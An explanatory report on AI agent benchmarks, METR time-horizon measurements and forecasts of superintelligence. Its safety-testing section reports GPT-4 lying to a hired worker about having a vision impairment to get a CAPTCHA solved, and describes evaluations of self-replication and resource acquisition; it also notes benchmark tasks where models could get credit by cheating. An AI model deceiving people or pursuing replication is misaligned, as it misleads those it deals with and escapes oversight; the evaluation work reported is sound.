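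By October 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4. That was more than four times the score of GPT-4 with plugins, but it doesn't cover models released in 2026. Some developers also publish a higher score called pass@N, which *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines as the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is correct, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust.

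### SWE-bench: fixing real software

Each SWE-bench task starts with an issue reported on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The model gets the report and the project's code, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and must write a patch, a file that lists its changes. The real fixes changed about 33 lines on average. A patch succeeds if the patched code passes tests that the original failed and nothing that worked before breaks.

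Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4 resolved none, although Jimenez and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of them to save money. When they gave the models exactly the files that needed changing, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% and GPT-4 1.7%. In the original setup, the newer Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.3%.

In these first tests, a search program picked some files, and the model had to write the whole patch in one go, without opening other files or running the code, so the results did not really measure agents. A human programmer would also struggle under these rules. Nearly three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could not be applied, usually because the format was wrong.

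In August 2024, OpenAI and the original researchers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that programmers had checked for fairness. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved about 81% of them in November 2025. Three months later, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

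### OSWorld: using a computer

In OSWorld, an agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual computer with ordinary programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. In the original experiments, agents were allowed 15 steps per task. The best overall score was 12.2%, and no model scored above 6.6% on tasks that involved several programs.

Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning. The models selected a button but clicked in the wrong place. They repeated actions that had not worked, and an unexpected window could completely disrupt their work. Longer records of earlier steps and sharper screenshots helped, so the models had lacked information as well as skill.

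Companies then began to train models for this work. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could move a cursor and type. It scored 15% on OSWorld using only screenshots. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the students' 72%.

### Weak models or weak scaffolds?

A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers call the second problem a lack of elicitation. One way to tell which problem caused a low score is to test the same model with a different scaffold.

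SWE-agent, a scaffold from the Princeton group behind SWE-bench, gave GPT-4 commands for searching through a project, editing files and running tests. This raised its score on the full test from 1.3% to 12.5%. But *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that many of those successes were doubtful. In about a third of them, the issue report contained the solution, and other patches passed the tests despite being wrong or incomplete. Without the doubtful successes, the score falls to 5.5%, though the paper's breakdown of the patches implies about 4.5%. Even the lower figure is more than three times the original score, which still includes any doubtful successes.

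*MAGIS* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison, because it used the same quarter of SWE-bench as the first GPT-4 test and, like that test, told the model which files to change. Its scaffold split the work among several copies of GPT-4 with different roles, such as manager, developer and tester, and scored eight times as high as GPT-4 had in the first test.

The scaffold around a model also affected its scores on the other tests. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists GAIA results for GPT-4 in several scaffolds, and GPT-4 did much better in one called FRIDAY than in Auto-GPT. *Agent S* (2024) nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on OSWorld, partly by storing experience from earlier tasks. *Agent Alpha* (2026) let a small model explore several possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

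| Model | Test | Simpler setup | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench | 1.3% | 12.5% (SWE-agent) |
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench, with the right files | 1.7% | 13.9% (MAGIS) |
| GPT-4 | GAIA | 4% | 24% (FRIDAY) |
| GPT-4o | OSWorld | 11% | 21% (Agent S) |
| GPT-5 mini | OSWorld | 54% (Agent S3) | 64% (Agent Alpha) |

The first published scores badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do. In late 2023 it was reported to resolve 0% of software issues, but with better tools the same model could resolve perhaps 5% to 10%.

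However, no scaffold nearly closed the gap with people. GPT-4 in FRIDAY still failed three quarters of the GAIA questions. Better models closed most of the gap. In 2025 the Princeton group released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, which resolved around 65% of SWE-bench Verified with a model from that year. The Verified issues are easier than the full set, but that can't account for most of the difference. BabyAGI had been about as long, but it lacked a model that could stay on task.

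Scaffolds also seem to matter less now, at least in proportion. Agent Alpha's gain of ten percentage points is useful but proportionally much smaller than the eightfold gain from MAGIS, and each task took more than three times as long with Agent Alpha. On GAIA, GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another. This is roughly what we would expect if newer models had learned in training to plan, use tools and check results, which earlier models had to be made to do by scaffolds.

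### What safety testers found

Safety researchers tested agents for a different reason, to find out whether a model could get money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep running without human help. Testers call this autonomous replication.

The Alignment Research Center's early tests, which OpenAI described when it released GPT-4, found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 had some help from a researcher and hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The episode showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone in pursuit of a goal, but not that it could carry out a long plan alone.

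The center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organization METR, built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on others. The team warned that its tests could not rule out much more capable agents in the near future, particularly if developers trained models for this kind of work.

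Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking, self-replication and reasoning about themselves, and found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. The team divided long tasks into milestones to see how far failed attempts got.

Milestones matter because a total score of zero hides partial progress. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at the replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. If it had succeeded 3% of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row would have been about 5%, so its true success rate on those tasks was probably below 3%. But because errors compound across steps, a modest gain in reliability could still raise that rate a lot.

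In the same tests, GPT-4o did much better on short tasks than on long ones. It solved 95% of the coding problems from OpenAI's research engineer interviews at least once in 100 attempts. It failed all ten attempts at METR's machine learning tasks, which take longer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used findings like these to assign official risk levels to their models. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic placed Claude 2, and later Claude 3, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were of little practical use to someone planning a catastrophe. Even low-level autonomous capabilities would have put a model at level 3.

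Under its framework of December 2023, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including autonomy. It rated both GPT-4o and o1 low on autonomy and medium overall. GPT-4o's overall rating came from its ability to persuade people, and o1's came from persuasion and its knowledge of biological and other weapons.

These ratings were reasonable for the models the companies had tested, but they depended on the scaffolds of the time. If SWE-agent could raise a score several-fold within months, testers had to allow for someone doing the same for replication. Anthropic's policy dealt with this by requiring a safety margin and repeated tests as models improved. The first model it released under level 3 protections was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, because of the model's knowledge of weapons rather than its autonomy.

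## How long a task could they finish alone?

GPT-4 could finish, on its own, about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By November 2026, the best public models could do the same with tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Both figures come from METR, the organization that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other machines. METR calls this measure a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

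METR's time horizon comes closer than any other measure to showing how much a model can do unaided. It describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long the model keeps running. METR calculates it mostly from software tasks that a program can check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted to put very different models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark can't do this, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones soon score near 100%. Their method has five steps:

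1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR recorded more than 800 attempts by professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
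3. Run the model on each task about eight times, using a scaffold that gives it tools. A program marks each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The tasks range from trivial questions to about a day's work or more:

| Human time | Example |
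|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that applies them |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster |

The formula for the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

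where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR's software looks for the values of *h* and *β* that best explain the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1, so the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten.

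### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

To find the horizon at 80%, set *P* to 0.8 and solve for *t*. This gives (*t*/*h*)^*β* = ¼, and therefore

*t* = *h* × (¼)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86. Its 80% horizon is then 60 × (¼)^(1/0.86), or about 12 minutes. The same curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
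| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

This example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If that ratio holds for GPT-4, the model was 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Under the compounding formula, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step, success falls from 80% to 50% when the task gets ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long. The real curves are flatter, partly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate can therefore reflect a mix of tasks the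 model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, and a user who learns which tasks the model is good at can get much better results than the average suggests.

Many jobs need more than 80% reliability, but METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them broken. The same author warned that some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or better.

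### The chatbots' horizons

These are METR's original estimates, as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
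| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.0 minutes |

The early reasoning model o1-preview scored highest, but only slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chatbot. The models from GPT-4 to GPT-4o are too close to rank, because METR's 95% interval for the original GPT-4, 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, includes the estimates for all of them.

Even the fourfold difference between GPT-4 and o1-preview may exaggerate how much the models improved. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, a range that includes the horizons of every chatbot from GPT-4 to o1-preview. In METR's tasks, a job that takes a person 25 minutes is apparently not much harder for an AI than one that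 takes three. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

GPT-4 and the later model o1 tended to fail in different ways. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had not worked, which it did in 12 runs, compared with two for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. However, o1's failures were on harder tasks, since it had succeeded at many that GPT-4 failed. Both models made roughly the same number of reasoning errors.

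### What the January 2026 revision changed

By late 2025, METR was running short of tasks that could challenge the best models. In January 2026 it replaced the original set with a larger one of 228 tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could get credit by cheating. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

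METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | Original estimate in minutes (95% interval) | Revised estimate in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | about 5 (3–10) |
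| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-4 seemed to have improved by more than half between March and November 2023 in the original estimates, but the two versions are practically equal in the revised ones.

The switch to Inspect explains only a small part of these changes. GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes when METR changed only the software, from Vivaria to Inspect, but on the new tasks the software made a difference of only about a minute. METR tested the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI retired the model, so the fall in its horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes must have come from the tasks and from chance.

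The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so progress looks faster. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days by the new estimates and every 165 days by the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new figures measure something slightly different.

Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep curves, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models by up to 20% and tended to lower those of weak ones. The January figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 is therefore probably a little low. Nguyen and Fithian give a figure of four minutes.

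### From minutes to 27 hours

The enlarged set of tasks was soon too easy as well. In March 2026, METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated and hardly useful for distinguishing between very strong models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

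The replacement came on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It used new, harder tasks and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The best models' horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

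Going from 3.5 minutes to 27 hours is an increase of about 460 times, or nearly nine doublings. It happened in the 44 months after GPT-4's release, which works out to one doubling every five months. This comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two estimates, and the uncertainty about GPT-4 alone means there could have been anywhere from about eight to ten doublings. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat region, the first three doublings also took much less improvement than the later ones.

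Still, no plausible error in these numbers would remove most of the growth. It was also faster than the long-run trend Kwa and colleagues had found, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 would have grown to only about four and a half hours.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she had joined METR, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is very close to her January forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks. One surprising measurement near the limit of what a benchmark can measure is weak evidence about how soon the next doubling will come.

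METR's paper used one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a model with that horizon might also be able to learn what it needs to know about a job. The paper's central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. Getting there from 27 hours would take 2.6 more doublings, or about nine and a half months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-4 was between 11 and 12 doublings away. No horizon length marks superintelligence, because even an AGI could in principle have an infinite horizon, meaning that it could finish a task of any length that a person could.

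Models did much worse when there was no clear way to check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that training with reinforcement learning is harder when feedback is slow or unclear, as it is when a researcher picks a new direction.

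Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But the 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, and there is no comparable figure for tasks that require judgment.

### Misreadings of the measure

METR describes a model's horizon as the amount of human labor, done in sequence, that the model can replace half the time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore refers to a person's working time, not the model's. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one without needing to know what the others had found. Debugging a complicated program is closer to what METR has in mind, since each repair can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

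The horizon also doesn't show how much of a job a model can take over. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that companies can automate, because a model that needs help half as often may also fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people constantly share METR's chart on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but METR rejects that inference.

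### Tidy tasks

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They are self-contained, have instructions that define success, and don't require negotiating with a colleague or guessing what a client wants. Kwa's team scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of a given length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which is METR's main reason for trusting the trend in the length of task models can finish more than the lengths themselves.

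The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compared contractors with its own staff on a few real problems in its software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. If the same ratio applied to the newest tasks, a horizon of 27 hours for a newcomer would be about 1.5 to 5.5 hours for someone who already knew the project. This estimate relies on a few problems at one organization, but it shows how much the horizon depends on which people are timed.

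Horizons can be very different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including tests of self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons on tasks that required looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes therefore applies only to software tasks.

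### Few timings for long tasks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many of the people fail. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set had no valid human timing. According to METR's own analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimated, which would overstate the strongest models' time horizons.

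METR argues that errors like these hardly affect the trend. Task lengths differ by a factor of thousands, so errors of a factor of two or three in places make little difference to the doubling time. In an outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Individual horizons were less reliable. If METR's timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

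The trend would be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers. The long tasks would then take a typical engineer longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than they appear to have. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A few tasks can also strongly affect a model's result. In 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. When METR later recalculated horizons using only its private tasks, most changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model was simply good at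 the public optimization problems, and that a handful of these was enough to move the estimate.

The shape of the curve also causes odd results. Strong models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the formula can account for these failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into passes. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes is less prone to this problem, because METR's set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that.

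### Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside the labs

The day after METR's November report, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

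For the strongest models available on September 1, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' own figures must therefore be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. (Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so its closeness to METR's measured 27 hours is a coincidence.)

One would expect a large gap from METR's earlier findings. If the companies measured tasks by how long they took staff who knew the work, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could explain a factor of five to 18, and messier tasks could explain much of the rest. The choice of an 80% success rate may matter even more. If a fifth of the requests in a company's records are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with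 the possibility that Anthropic, which has not released similar data, is far ahead of the other two.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is harder for METR to answer than Naam's other finding, because METR's defense against most criticism is that the trend holds even where the level is wrong, and here the trend itself seems to differ. But the comparison covers only four months at one company, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

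Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the November report, also welcomed its more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Epoch AI tested six models more directly by giving them real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

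## How soon was superintelligence expected, and who was right?

In 2023 and 2024, forecasts of superintelligence, or of AI that could do all human work, ranged from a few years away to almost a century. Most of those dates are still in the future. People who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate about nearer milestones, and the cautious forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Some of the boldest predictions have also failed.

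### What AI companies expected

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive "this decade", and gave no argument for that date. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had chosen to prepare for superintelligence instead of the easier case of AGI because it was very unsure how fast AI would develop, which makes the statement closer to a precaution than a forecast.

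OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never got that share. If they are right, the announcement is weaker evidence of what OpenAI as a whole expected.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that the date of human-level AI depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person through an hour of conversation could be two or three years away. That threshold is much lower than superintelligence.

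Other company heads gave dates in 2024. Mind Matters reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI that broadly exceeds human intelligence within "a few thousand days", which would mean the early 2030s, and that Elon Musk said such AI could arrive by 2026.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of the period, conducted in October 2023. The team asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the team fitted a curve to each set of answers. The average of these curves gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

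This milestone includes physical work, but it falls slightly short of superintelligence because the machines need only be slightly better than people. In a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of the milestone, and a 60% chance within 30 years. So the typical researcher probably expected superintelligence well after 2047.

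The dates depended heavily on the wording:

| Question | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks: "In how many years will the chance be 50%?" | 2040 |
| All tasks: "What is the chance within 20 years?" | 2057 |
| All tasks, both wordings combined | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2116 |

The last row is odd, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents may have thought more about physical work when considering jobs, or they may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when automation would be feasible. They also answered questions about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific workers before the question about all occupations, which may have made full automation seem harder.

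Only 15% of the people invited took part, though the team found no sign that this changed the results much. The change since the previous survey is more informative than any single date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks only moved from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

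The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. The researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, regularly proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27.

### What the skeptics expected

Yann LeCun said in late 2023 that superintelligence was not coming soon, according to PetaPixel's *Text-Based AI Won’t Result in Human-Like Intelligence, Meta Exec Says* (2023). He expected AI to match the intelligence of a cat or a dog years before it matched that of a person.

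His main reason was that text is a poor source of information about the world. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text a modern language model trains on, and that the model still doesn't learn that if A is B, then B is A (the reversal curse).

LeCun also argued that language models were not held back by their size. In remarks from February 2024 in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he estimated that a cat has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Yet a cat can remember, understand its physical surroundings and plan complex actions, and he thought language models could do none of these things well.

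Like LeCun, Gary Marcus gave reasons for doubt more often than dates, and doubts of this kind are difficult to score.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The most detailed case for an early date was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team. In the first, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he meant by "AGI".

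Aschenbrenner's method was to measure how much the inputs to AI had grown and assume that they would keep growing. He counted in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about three. He looked at three sources of progress:

- Computing power. GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, and the long-run trend was about half an order of magnitude a year.
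- Algorithmic efficiency. Better methods get the same result from less computation. He estimated that this also added about half an order of magnitude a year.
- "Unhobbling". This means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. On METR's agent tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% as released and nearly 40% with better training and scaffolds.

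A tenfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as a tenfold increase in hardware, so the first two can be added together as "effective compute":

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6 (best guess 5) |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude means 100,000 times as much effective compute. The two trends together add one order of magnitude a year, so they would add almost five between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027.

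To illustrate the effect of this increase, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He thought another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs.

Unhobbling would meanwhile turn the chatbot into an agent. He thought GPT-4 lacked the ability to learn about a particular workplace, use a computer, or think for a long time. He reckoned that its few hundred tokens of useful reasoning were like a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute, and that a million tokens would be like a month of full-time work. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their errors over that many tokens.

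The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system would work on AI research, complete a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and quickly produce superintelligence.

### Where the extrapolation is weakest

Much of the argument depends on comparing AI models with children, but no measure exists for that comparison. In a critique of the essays, Lawfare calls the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high school student the first "leap of faith". GPT-4 outscored most first-time bar candidates but did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, and unlike a high school student, it could not learn from experience.

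Even if GPT-4 had been a good match for a high school student, the trend lines wouldn't show how much compute it would take to match an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner assigned human ages to the models after seeing what they could do, and no law connects a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute with a certain number of years of human development.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that developers were running out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large collection of web pages held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training repeatedly on the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He said there was "a very real chance" that this shortage would stall progress, but he expected the labs to find a way around it.

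He also wrote that spending could not grow tenfold every few years forever, and that if AGI did not arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

The argument about superintelligence is the most speculative part. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a hundred million automated researchers with no additional chips would spend much of their time waiting. How much this would slow them down is still one of the main disagreements in 2026.

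### How these forecasts look in December 2026

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: superintelligence could arrive this decade | Too early to score |
| Amodei: like an educated person for an hour, by 2025 or 2026 | Roughly right, but no agreed test |
| Altman: a few thousand days | Too early to score |
| Musk: smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Researchers: machines better at all tasks, 50% by 2047 | Too early to score |
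| Researchers: a long-standing mathematical problem, 50% by 2050 | Happened in 2026 |
| LeCun: superintelligence not coming soon | Right so far |
| Aschenbrenner: AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open for another year |

OpenAI's forecast is also almost impossible to refute, because something that "could" arrive by 2030 may fail to arrive without making the statement false.

Amodei's threshold was modest, and AI models have probably passed it. GPT-5, released two years after his interview, scored only 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale, but about half of its missing points were for memory, a weakness that would barely show in an hour's conversation. When Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast about three years after his first interview, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a large margin for a forecast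 of two or three years.

The researchers' forecasts for mathematics look worst. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, three years after the survey. An even chance by 2050 leaves room for an early success, but AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

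Todd also describes a similar survey from December 2024, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. OpenAI had released o1 between the two surveys, but the expected date had apparently not moved closer. Marcus later made the same mistake. When the former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress of this kind in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

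LeCun was right that superintelligence was not imminent, but later progress has weakened many of his reasons. Models have become much better at planning and reasoning while still learning mostly from text. His case is stronger on the physical world, which models still understood poorly in 2025.

Aschenbrenner's best predictions were about unhobbling, the part of his argument he could not quantify. The first reasoning model, o1, came out three months after his essay, and Anthropic's computer-using version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a month later. He also expected models to match experts on GPQA within a generation or two, and o3 matched them.

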